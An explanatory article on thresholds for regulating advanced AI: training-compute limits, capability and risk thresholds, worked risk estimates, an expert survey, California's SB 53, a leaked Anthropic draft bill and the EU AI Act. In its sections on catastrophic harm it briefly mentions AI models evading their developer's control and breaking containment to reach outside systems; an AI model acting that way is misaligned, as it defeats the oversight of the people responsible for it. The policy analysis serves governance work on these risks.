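# Capability thresholds for regulating advanced AI: compute, weapons potential, misuse and dependability

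## What a regulatory threshold for AI is

A regulatory threshold for AI is a point, fixed in advance, at which extra duties or restrictions begin to apply to an AI model, an AI system or a company. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) to train a general-purpose model.

Governments want thresholds because they need a way to decide which AI models to examine closely. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a popular website for sharing AI models, reported more than 2 million public models in 2025, and theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026) gives a figure of 2.96 million public model repositories for August 2026. Very few of these could help anyone kill thousands of people or shut down a power grid, so the worry centres on the most capable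 models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new releases in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such testing takes specialists, time and often privileged access to the model. No agency can test three million models this way, but none would want to skip the tests for the few that could be dangerous.

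### Models, weights and computing power

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using a very large set of numbers, called weights. During pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of development, the developer runs the program on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the program's errors. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

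After pre-training comes fine-tuning, in which the developer or someone else trains the model further on a smaller set of examples so that it does better at one task or behaves differently. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated in *Training Compute Thresholds* that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as many operations as pre-training.

Who can fine-tune a model depends on how its developer releases it. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can monitor use and cut off people who abuse the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can then run and alter the model on their own machines, and the developer can't take it back. A product like ChatGPT is a system that combines one or more models with a chat interface, web access and filters. A rule can apply to the model or to the system, and the choice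 matters because a filter that makes the system safe doesn't restrict someone who runs the model without it.

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one such step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole of its training. The laws count this total regardless of how fast the operations are performed, so ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, from September 2024, is wrong to describe 10^26 as a number of calculations per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 of the chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in a week, and ten times as many to reach 10^26.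 Real training runs take longer, and their chips run below full speed.

Using a trained model also takes computing power, called inference compute. A single short answer needs only a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. But many recent models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and Bengio and colleagues find that improvements have increasingly come from this extra computation during use and from techniques applied after pre-training. A count of training operations does not capture gains from running the model for longer.

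### The four jobs of a threshold

Crossing a threshold can have four different consequences. The regulator may select the model for scrutiny, which means the developer has to report it and have it tested. It may require safeguards that keep dangerous abilities from being used, such as refusals, monitoring and limits on access. It may block release until the developer has shown that the model is safe enough. Or it may stop development, so that the company cannot continue training the model or start on a successor. A single law can do all of these. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside companies, set safety standards, allow the government to block a release and permit limits on how fast capabilities grow.

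What a threshold is used for determines how good the evidence must be and how early it must be available. A ban requires better evidence than an order to test a model, because a mistaken ban deprives the developer of its product, while a mistaken testing order means losing some money and a few weeks. Regulators deciding whether to block a release can wait for a finished model that evaluators can examine, but a rule meant to prevent a training run must rely on information available before the run begins.

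Existing thresholds mostly concern what developers must do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticises them for barely addressing who may then obtain the capability, and proposes using the same thresholds and tests to decide which users get access to what. This would be a safeguard in the sense used here.

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that decisions become ad hoc if regulators judge each model on its merits instead of fixing a threshold in advance. A company that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model also has strong reasons to find its risks acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists preventing such motivated reasoning among the benefits of stating acceptable risk beforehand. Loose wording removes this benefit.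 *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a useful standard for risk thresholds: several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on the same model.

### What a threshold can measure

Five types of threshold recur in laws, bills and company policies. They differ in what they measure and in how soon anyone can measure it.

| Type | What it measures | When it can first be measured | Example |
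|---|---|---|---|
| Company size | Revenue or other resources of the developer | Before any model exists | $500 million in annual revenue |
| Compute threshold | Total operations in training | As an estimate before training, as a count afterwards | 10^25 FLOP |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do | Once there is a trained or partly trained model to test | Clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen |
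| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | Once there are estimates of capability, safeguards and likely use | At most a stated rise in the chance of a given attack |
| Red line | A capability or behaviour unacceptable whatever the safeguards | When a test or an incident reveals it | Ability to overthrow a government |

The measures available earliest are generally the least directly related to harm. Company size is on the public record, but it mainly shows who can afford compliance, so it is usually combined with another measure. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), a June 2026 discussion draft of the act would have covered companies that had at least $500 million in annual revenue and had trained a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

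Training compute is a better indicator, because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. It is also easy to calculate, and outsiders such as the cloud company that rents out the chips can check it. Still, Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They recommend using it as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny. They would also let a regulator require precautionary safeguards for models above the threshold, provided the developer may drop them once tests show they were unnecessary.

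Capability thresholds come closer to what people fear, and companies use them more than any other type in their own safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum regards them as a compromise, more closely tied to danger than compute and easier to measure than risk. Their weakness is that danger also depends on context. The same skill in biology is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that only vetted laboratories can use.

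A risk threshold takes that context into account. US aviation rules have long used one, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Aviation regulators can work with such a figure because they have decades of data and understand how aircraft fail. Advanced AI has little history, and it may fail in new ways. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose using risk thresholds indirectly for now. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out the capability level at which a model would exceed it, and rely mainly on that capability threshold.

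Red lines resemble capability thresholds, and the same ability can appear in both. A developer may proceed past a capability threshold if it adds the required safeguards, but it may not proceed past a red line at all. The ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 is a red line. It covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the US government, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

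Any of these thresholds can be fixed or change over time. The research group Epoch AI uses both kinds in its database. It calls a model "large-scale" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, whatever the year, and "frontier" if it ranked among the top five by training compute when it came out. A fixed threshold is simple to apply, but it covers more models as the industry grows. In September 2024, ABC News reported that no publicly available model met a proposed Californian threshold based on 10^26 operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 the following year, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by the legal blog Inside Privacy.

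### Two kinds of error

Every threshold used as a proxy for danger includes some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. These two errors are connected. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous, and the regulator selects models by training compute alone.

| Threshold | Models selected | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught | Dangerous models missed |
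|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (examine everything) | 100 | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 40 | 5 | 35 | 0 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 15 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Raising the threshold from 10^24 to 10^25 spares 24 harmless models but misses one dangerous model. The lower threshold can be sensible for deciding which models to evaluate but very bad for deciding which to ban. If each evaluation costs $1 million, the lower threshold adds 25 evaluations and costs $25 million more, which is cheap if the extra dangerous model could have caused an epidemic and the evaluation leads to its containment. If a ban costs each developer $500 million, the lower threshold costs the developers of the 24 harmless models $12 billion in total.

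Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the regulator needs better information, which usually comes from testing the models that the filter selects. If a capability test correctly classifies four out of five of both the dangerous and the harmless models among the 40 above 10^24 FLOP, it flags 4 of the 5 dangerous models and 7 of the 35 harmless ones. False alarms still outnumber true ones because dangerous models are rare, but the developers of the other 29 models can carry on. A test can't make up for a filter set too high. With the filter at 10^26 FLOP, even a perfect test would find only 2 of the 5 dangerous models, because nobody would test the other 3.

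The political argument over compute thresholds has largely been about these two errors. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz was concerned about harmless models, and in remarks quoted by ABC News he asked what would happen if curing cancer turned out to require a model of 10^26 operations. Yacine Jernite, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, worried that a threshold would miss dangerous models, since developers were getting more out of smaller ones. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the Californian proposal, defended its high threshold as a way to spare models that tests indicated could not cause critical harm.

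Wiener's defence depends on knowing which models are dangerous. The invented table includes that information, but real regulators have only test results, and Bengio and colleagues caution that a failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. The number of models above a threshold can also be uncertain. Epoch AI's list of publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, includes 33 models, and Epoch could not confidently rule out another 22.

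### From compute to mixed measures

Thresholds for advanced AI entered government policy in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Companies have based their thresholds on capability, starting with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Similar frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie stronger safeguards to what a model can do. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws on frontier models that California, New York and Illinois have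 since enacted. The federal bills of 2026 mix several measures. In the original FRONTIER Act, for example, some obligations depend on what a system can do, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), and audits depend on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN.

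## Deciding which harm the threshold should prevent, and how much risk is too much

A regulator has to decide which harm the threshold should prevent before choosing what to measure, because the same model could be harmless by one standard and dangerous by another. A threshold against biological attacks needs tests of biology skills, while one against mass fraud would depend more on how well a model imitates people and how many criminals can use it.

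Companies' safety policies mostly cover harms that would come as a single disaster, such as a biological attack, a large cyberattack or a model escaping human control. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* argues for a wider list that includes discrimination, misinformation and economic disruption, since a focus on disasters leaves out harms that build up slowly. But it is difficult to set a threshold for slow harms, because there is usually no single event to prevent, and testing a model reveals little about how thousands of employers will use it to sort job applications. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that criteria based on capabilities are poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights, because a model's test performance does not reveal those risks.

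### Drawing the path from model to harm

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to harm. In a biological attack, for example, someone who wants to kill many people and has access to the model might use it to choose a pathogen and learn how to make it. They would then obtain the materials, get the laboratory work right and release the pathogen before the police noticed. The disease would then spread faster than health authorities could contain it.

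An attack can fail at any of these steps, so the threat model shows which abilities matter. If amateurs usually fail at the laboratory work, a model that recites textbook facts adds little danger, while one that can find the mistake in a failed experiment adds a lot. Testers would then look for troubleshooting skill, for instance by comparing how far novices get with and without the model. The threat model also shows where defences outside the AI company could help. For example, firms that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders.

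Without a threat model, a capability threshold is a guess about what makes a model dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' capability thresholds often neglect outside circumstances, such as who might attack, which makes the resulting safeguards harder to justify. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds that much threat modelling is not public, and that companies and researchers often don't clearly explain why a model above a given threshold would be dangerous. Some secrecy is sensible because a detailed account of how an attack could succeed would help attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is in the right place.

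### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Once the path to harm is clear, the regulator has to decide how much risk to accept. Older industries set numerical limits. US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, according to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

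AI companies tend to be much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety policies, gave one policy 3% on how well it defined its risk tolerance. The company ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the term, and promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level. The review notes that the company will operate with some limit anyway and recommends publishing that limit, ideally as a probability and a severity for each type of risk.

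Risk limits differ between industries and countries, as Koessler and colleagues note, so a regulator who wanted to copy one from nuclear power or aviation would first have to justify the choice. The aviation limit is also set per flight-hour, which regulators can count. If a country's airlines fly 50 million hours a year, the limit allows one such failure about every 20 years, so a regulator who sees three in one year knows that something is wrong. AI has no obvious equivalent to the flight-hour, and a limit for each model could allow a much higher total risk. If all 33 models known to have passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 were at a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total risk would be about 1 in 300 a year.

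AI also lacks aviation's long record of failures, and any record would soon be out of date because a developer may replace a model within months and customers use it for purposes nobody planned. Failures from misuse also aren't random, because attackers look for weak spots and try again after the developer fixes them.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that terrorists make 5 attempts a year at a biological attack and that each has a 0.2% chance of success. The chance of a successful attack is then about 1% a year (5 × 0.2%). A new AI model triples the success rate to 0.6%, which raises the yearly chance to about 3%. The model has added 2 percentage points. If a successful attack kills 10,000 people, the model adds 200 expected deaths a year:

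5 attempts × 0.2% × (3 − 1) × 10,000 deaths = 200

The 3 in the formula is the factor by which the model multiplies the success rate, and subtracting 1 removes the risk that existed without the model. "Expected" means an average over many possible years. In most years nobody would die, and about one year in 33 would have 10,000 deaths or more.

The result should be expressed in percentage points and deaths. "The model triples the risk" sounds equally alarming whether the risk goes from 1% to 3% or from one in a million to three in a million, but the second increase would add only 0.02 expected deaths a year. Koessler and colleagues accordingly express their sample thresholds as a maximum increase in percentage points.

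If the regulator will accept no more than 50 added deaths a year, the model fails, because its figure is 200. The table shows what happens if one of the inputs is wrong.

| Change to one input | Added expected deaths a year | Within the limit of 50? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | No |
| 50 attempts a year instead of 5 | 2,000 | No |
| 1 attempt every two years instead of 5 a year | 20 | Yes |
| Success rate without the model of 0.02% instead of 0.2% | 20 | Yes |
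| 1,000 deaths per attack instead of 10,000 | 20 | Yes |
| 100,000 deaths per attack instead of 10,000 | 2,000 | No |
| Model raises the success rate by a fifth instead of tripling it | 20 | Yes |

A tenfold change in any one input changes the estimate tenfold and can reverse the decision. Errors of that size are quite possible, because serious attempts at biological attacks are rare and the people behind them conceal their work. If two inputs could each be ten times too high or too low, the estimate could lie anywhere between 2 and 20,000 deaths. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line.

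The figure of 200 deaths also assumes that nothing stops the attackers from using the model. If safeguards block nine out of ten attackers, the figure falls to 20. Risk managers call the risk before safeguards the inherent risk and the risk after safeguards the residual risk. A threshold has to specify which one it limits, or a company and its regulator could disagree about the same model's risk by a factor of ten.

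### Why risk estimates should not decide alone

Nobody can yet estimate the risk of an advanced AI model reliably, as the swings in the table illustrate. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds instead of deciding each release directly. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates improved.

We can work backwards through the example from a limit of 50 expected deaths a year. At 10,000 deaths per attack, that limit allows 0.005 extra successful attacks a year. With 5 attempts a year, the success rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points, from 0.2% to 0.3%. A model would therefore reach the capability threshold if it made attackers 1.5 times as likely to succeed. Testers can't measure that directly, but they can study how much a model helps people with the difficult steps, which is easier than estimating the number of terrorists.

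The threshold still depends on an uncertain estimate of the number of attempts. If there is only one attempt every two years, the same calculation puts the threshold at 6 times instead of 1.5. But experts can debate that number once, in advance. If each release required a new risk estimate, a company could get the answer it wanted by choosing a lower number of attempts.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends allowing for errors with a margin of safety and "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of caution. But margins can become impractical. If the regulator in the example wanted to be safe even with 50 attempts a year, it would have to lower the capability threshold from 1.5 to 1.05 times. An experiment with a few dozen volunteers could not detect an effect that small, so no developer could show that its model was below the threshold.

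It is also difficult to decide what to compare the model with. Many AI companies estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies compare a new model with human performance, while others use their own previous model or a competitor's. They warn that a moving baseline can hide a gradual rise in total risk. In the example, six successive models that each raised the success rate by a fifth over the previous one would add 20, 24, 29, 35, 41 and just under 50 expected deaths a year. Each would pass the limit of 50, but together they would add about 199, almost the same number as the single model that failed. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available before the first of the six models, would avoid this problem.

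No calculation produces the limit of 50 itself. Regulators in other industries have set limits by consulting experts, borrowing from similar industries, weighing costs against benefits and looking at the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving. Each method has problems when applied to AI. Ziosi and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and harms are hard to price. Driving is a weak guide because drivers choose the risk and get the benefit, while the victims of an epidemic did not choose to release the model. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make this judgement for everyone else.

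### What experts agree on

The largest collection of expert opinion on these questions is a survey by Schuett and colleagues, published in August 2025. It was a joint project of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In September and October 2024, 166 experts rated 98 statements about thresholds on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

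| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Compute thresholds should help pick out systems for scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
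| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts agreed most strongly about process. They wanted thresholds that outsiders can check, and they rejected thresholds set by companies alone more firmly than any other proposal. They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics and the people affected (1.08).

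The experts' answers on risk thresholds partly support Koessler and colleagues. The experts wanted risk estimates to inform release decisions and doubted the methods for making them. But they only weakly supported the specific proposal to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds, and private-sector respondents were slightly against it (−0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else). The experts mildly supported borrowing risk thresholds from other safety-critical industries (0.61), but also mildly agreed with the objection that such thresholds may not apply to AI (0.82).

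Private-sector respondents differed most from the others on compute. They leaned against using training compute to identify systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). This could reflect self-interest, since companies would bear the cost of the scrutiny, or better knowledge of how much developers can now achieve with less compute. The survey results fit either explanation. The private-sector group was also small, at about 25 of the 116 people who completed the survey (21.6%).

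Some participants doubted that thresholds are a suitable tool for advanced AI, because the things thresholds depend on are so hard to measure. One contributor to a public consultation held alongside the survey wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability" of harm. It is unclear how common such doubts are, because the questionnaire had no question about whether thresholds were appropriate. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that asking 98 questions about thresholds may have suggested that thresholds were desirable.

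The survey has other limits. The organisers invited 379 people, most from the OECD's network of AI experts, and fewer than half took part. Nearly a third of respondents were based in the United States. Jonas Schuett, the survey's lead author, also co-wrote the paper on risk thresholds with Koessler. The survey is good evidence that policy specialists distrust company-set thresholds, but weaker evidence on more detailed questions such as how many threshold levels there should be.

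### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Legislators have had to choose numbers without waiting for agreement. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, the incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source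 other than an AI model.

The law therefore combines a level of harm with a short list of threat models, but it doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. A 3% yearly chance of 10,000 deaths would presumably count as "material", but it is unclear whether a one-in-a-million chance would. The law also limits catastrophic harm to single incidents, so 60 deaths would qualify if a model contributed to them in one attack, but not if they occurred in 60 separate incidents.

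These gaps have limited consequences in SB 53, because the figures determine only what large developers must assess, plan for and disclose. The law also sets lower thresholds for some reporting duties. A developer must report a loss of control that causes a single death or injury, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had been showing members of Congress. The bill used similar figures, but with much heavier consequences. According to Reuters, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model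 evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order, and no other part of the government could suspend a model.

The draft required stronger evidence of danger than Anthropic's own earlier proposal did. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, suggested that an agency could seek remedies when an assessment found a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. It mentioned imminent risk only as a reason to let the agency act provisionally or to speed up the court case.

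| | SB 53 | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | In line with SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Likelihood | Foreseeable and material | Significant, after safeguards | Foreseeable and imminent |
| Main consequence | Planning, disclosure and reporting | Fines, bans on further releases, in extreme cases limits on models already in use | Court order blocking release or use |

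Several critics objected that the draft made it too hard to block a model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, called the test "an absurdly high bar" in comments reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Calvin noted that the agency would have to show both an imminent risk of catastrophe and, in detail, why no alternative to blocking would prevent it. The court would have to consider how blocking would harm the developer, users and the public. Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

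The worked example shows why the word "imminent" matters. A model that adds 200 expected deaths a year is very dangerous, but the chance of an attack in any one week is tiny, so the government would struggle to call the risk imminent. By the time it had evidence of a particular plot, the attackers might already have the instructions they needed. If the developer had released the weights, a court order could not get them back.

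Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) also criticises the size of the figures, because a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below them and AI-powered fraud would not count. The article goes too far in concluding that the government could not regulate such a model. Under the draft, only the power to block depended on an imminent catastrophe, not the requirements for testing, disclosure and independent evaluation.

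Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said that the figures came directly from California law and did not free companies from liability. He said that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government could never use it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought the draft was weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act in important ways, but he saw some sense in the concern about abuse, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could misuse an emergency shutdown power.

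The appeal to California law is only partly convincing. The numbers are the same, but in SB 53 they trigger paperwork, and the risk need only be "material". A higher standard of proof for blocking a model is reasonable, since a mistaken ban does far more harm than a mistaken report. But a regulator can demand strong evidence that a model is dangerous without requiring that the disaster be imminent. Mowshowitz argues that when a mistake could be irreversible, the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. This would deal with the delay, but it would address Bullock's worry about abuse only if the court could overturn the order quickly.

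Mowshowitz also tested the figures against an incident involving Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. It caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage, so it would not have met the threshold, although he thought any reasonable person would want such an event reported. However, Cimino said that the draft required developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, and that it let a court halt both the release and a company's internal use of a dangerous model.

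Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would rewrite part of the draft. The company made a firm commitment only on preemption, the extent to which the federal law would override state laws. On the harm figures, Cimino said only that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds", and he offered to keep discussing the standard of proof for blocking a model.

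## Counting training compute and drawing a line

Legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly used training compute to select which models deserve a closer look. This selection has to happen before a government can argue in court that a model is dangerous.

### Why compute became the first filter

Around 2020, researchers found that a language model's errors in predicting text shrink predictably as its developer uses more compute to train it. Heim and Koessler base their case for compute thresholds on these patterns, known as scaling laws. A model that predicts text better also tends to be better at tasks such as writing code. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people rely on it, so its failures matter more too. Researchers have measured the link between compute and prediction errors many times, but the link between capability and harm is less certain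 because it depends on who the attackers are and what other obstacles they face.

The biggest practical advantage of compute is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, because it has to reserve thousands of chips well in advance. Nobody can count a model's users that early. A cloud company can also check how long a customer ran its chips, and it doesn't need to see the model or the training data to do so.

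Compute is expensive, so small firms fall below a compute threshold without needing a separate exemption. Developers can't easily avoid the threshold by using less compute, since this usually makes the model worse. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but they expect this to weaken a threshold gradually.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number. The Commission's examples include a language model with 3.8 billion weights that took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another had only 600 million weights but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on about 11 times as much text. If a threshold were based on size alone, the first model would rank higher.

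### Two ways to count operations

The guidelines describe two methods of estimating training compute, and developers may use either. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. Tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from, usually a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. The model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per weight.

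Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Suppose a developer runs 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 70 days, or about 6 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. The Commission puts the peak speed of an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second, so the total is:

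16,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 6,048,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This hypothetical run would pass 10^25 on its 19th day. The same chips would need about six months to reach 10^26.

Developers know how many chips they used and for how long, but utilisation is harder to determine. At 30% utilisation, the same run used 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 50% it used 4.8 × 10^25. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions and to keep tracking compute if their first estimate is below the threshold.

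Chips can work faster with less precise numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so a developer that switches to 8-bit numbers could reach the threshold in about half the time.

### A strong model below the threshold

The formula based on parameters works for dense models, which use all of their weights for every token. Many newer models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of the model into smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

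6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

DeepSeek-V3 was one of the strongest models in the world when it came out, but its training took only a third of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 12 times as much. A regulator who relied only on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have examined GPT-4o but not DeepSeek-V3.

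### The EU's presumption and how to rebut it

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that its model will reach it. The Commission says developers should estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, so the notification may be due before the model exists. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

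The developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has the burden of proving that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, for instance with test results or, if training is not finished, forecast results. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case and end if the Commission agrees. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

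Safeguards don't help a developer escape classification. The Commission treats a capable model with good filters as a model with systemic risk whose developer is managing the risk. Otherwise, a developer could avoid having its safeguards checked by claiming that they worked.

The meaning of "most advanced" changes as models improve. The Commission says it has no fixed level of capability in mind and will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A developer with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have a much better case in 2026 than in 2023, when few models had used more. By early 2025, xAI had trained Grok-3 with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The rebuttal procedure can thus free developers of older or weaker models from their duties even if the threshold in the act stays the same, but each developer has to make its own case.

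The European Commission can also classify a model that falls below the threshold. According to its questions and answers on the act, it may consider test results, the number of users, how well the model scales and which tools it can use. The Commission could have used this power on DeepSeek-V3, but only after learning enough about the model to justify doing so. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

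Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed other parts of the AI Act but kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule.

### The lower EU threshold and the one-third rule

The EU also needed a way to tell which models count as general-purpose, because their providers have lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy. The Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate text, speech, images or video. However, a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP doesn't count if it can do nothing else, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can count.

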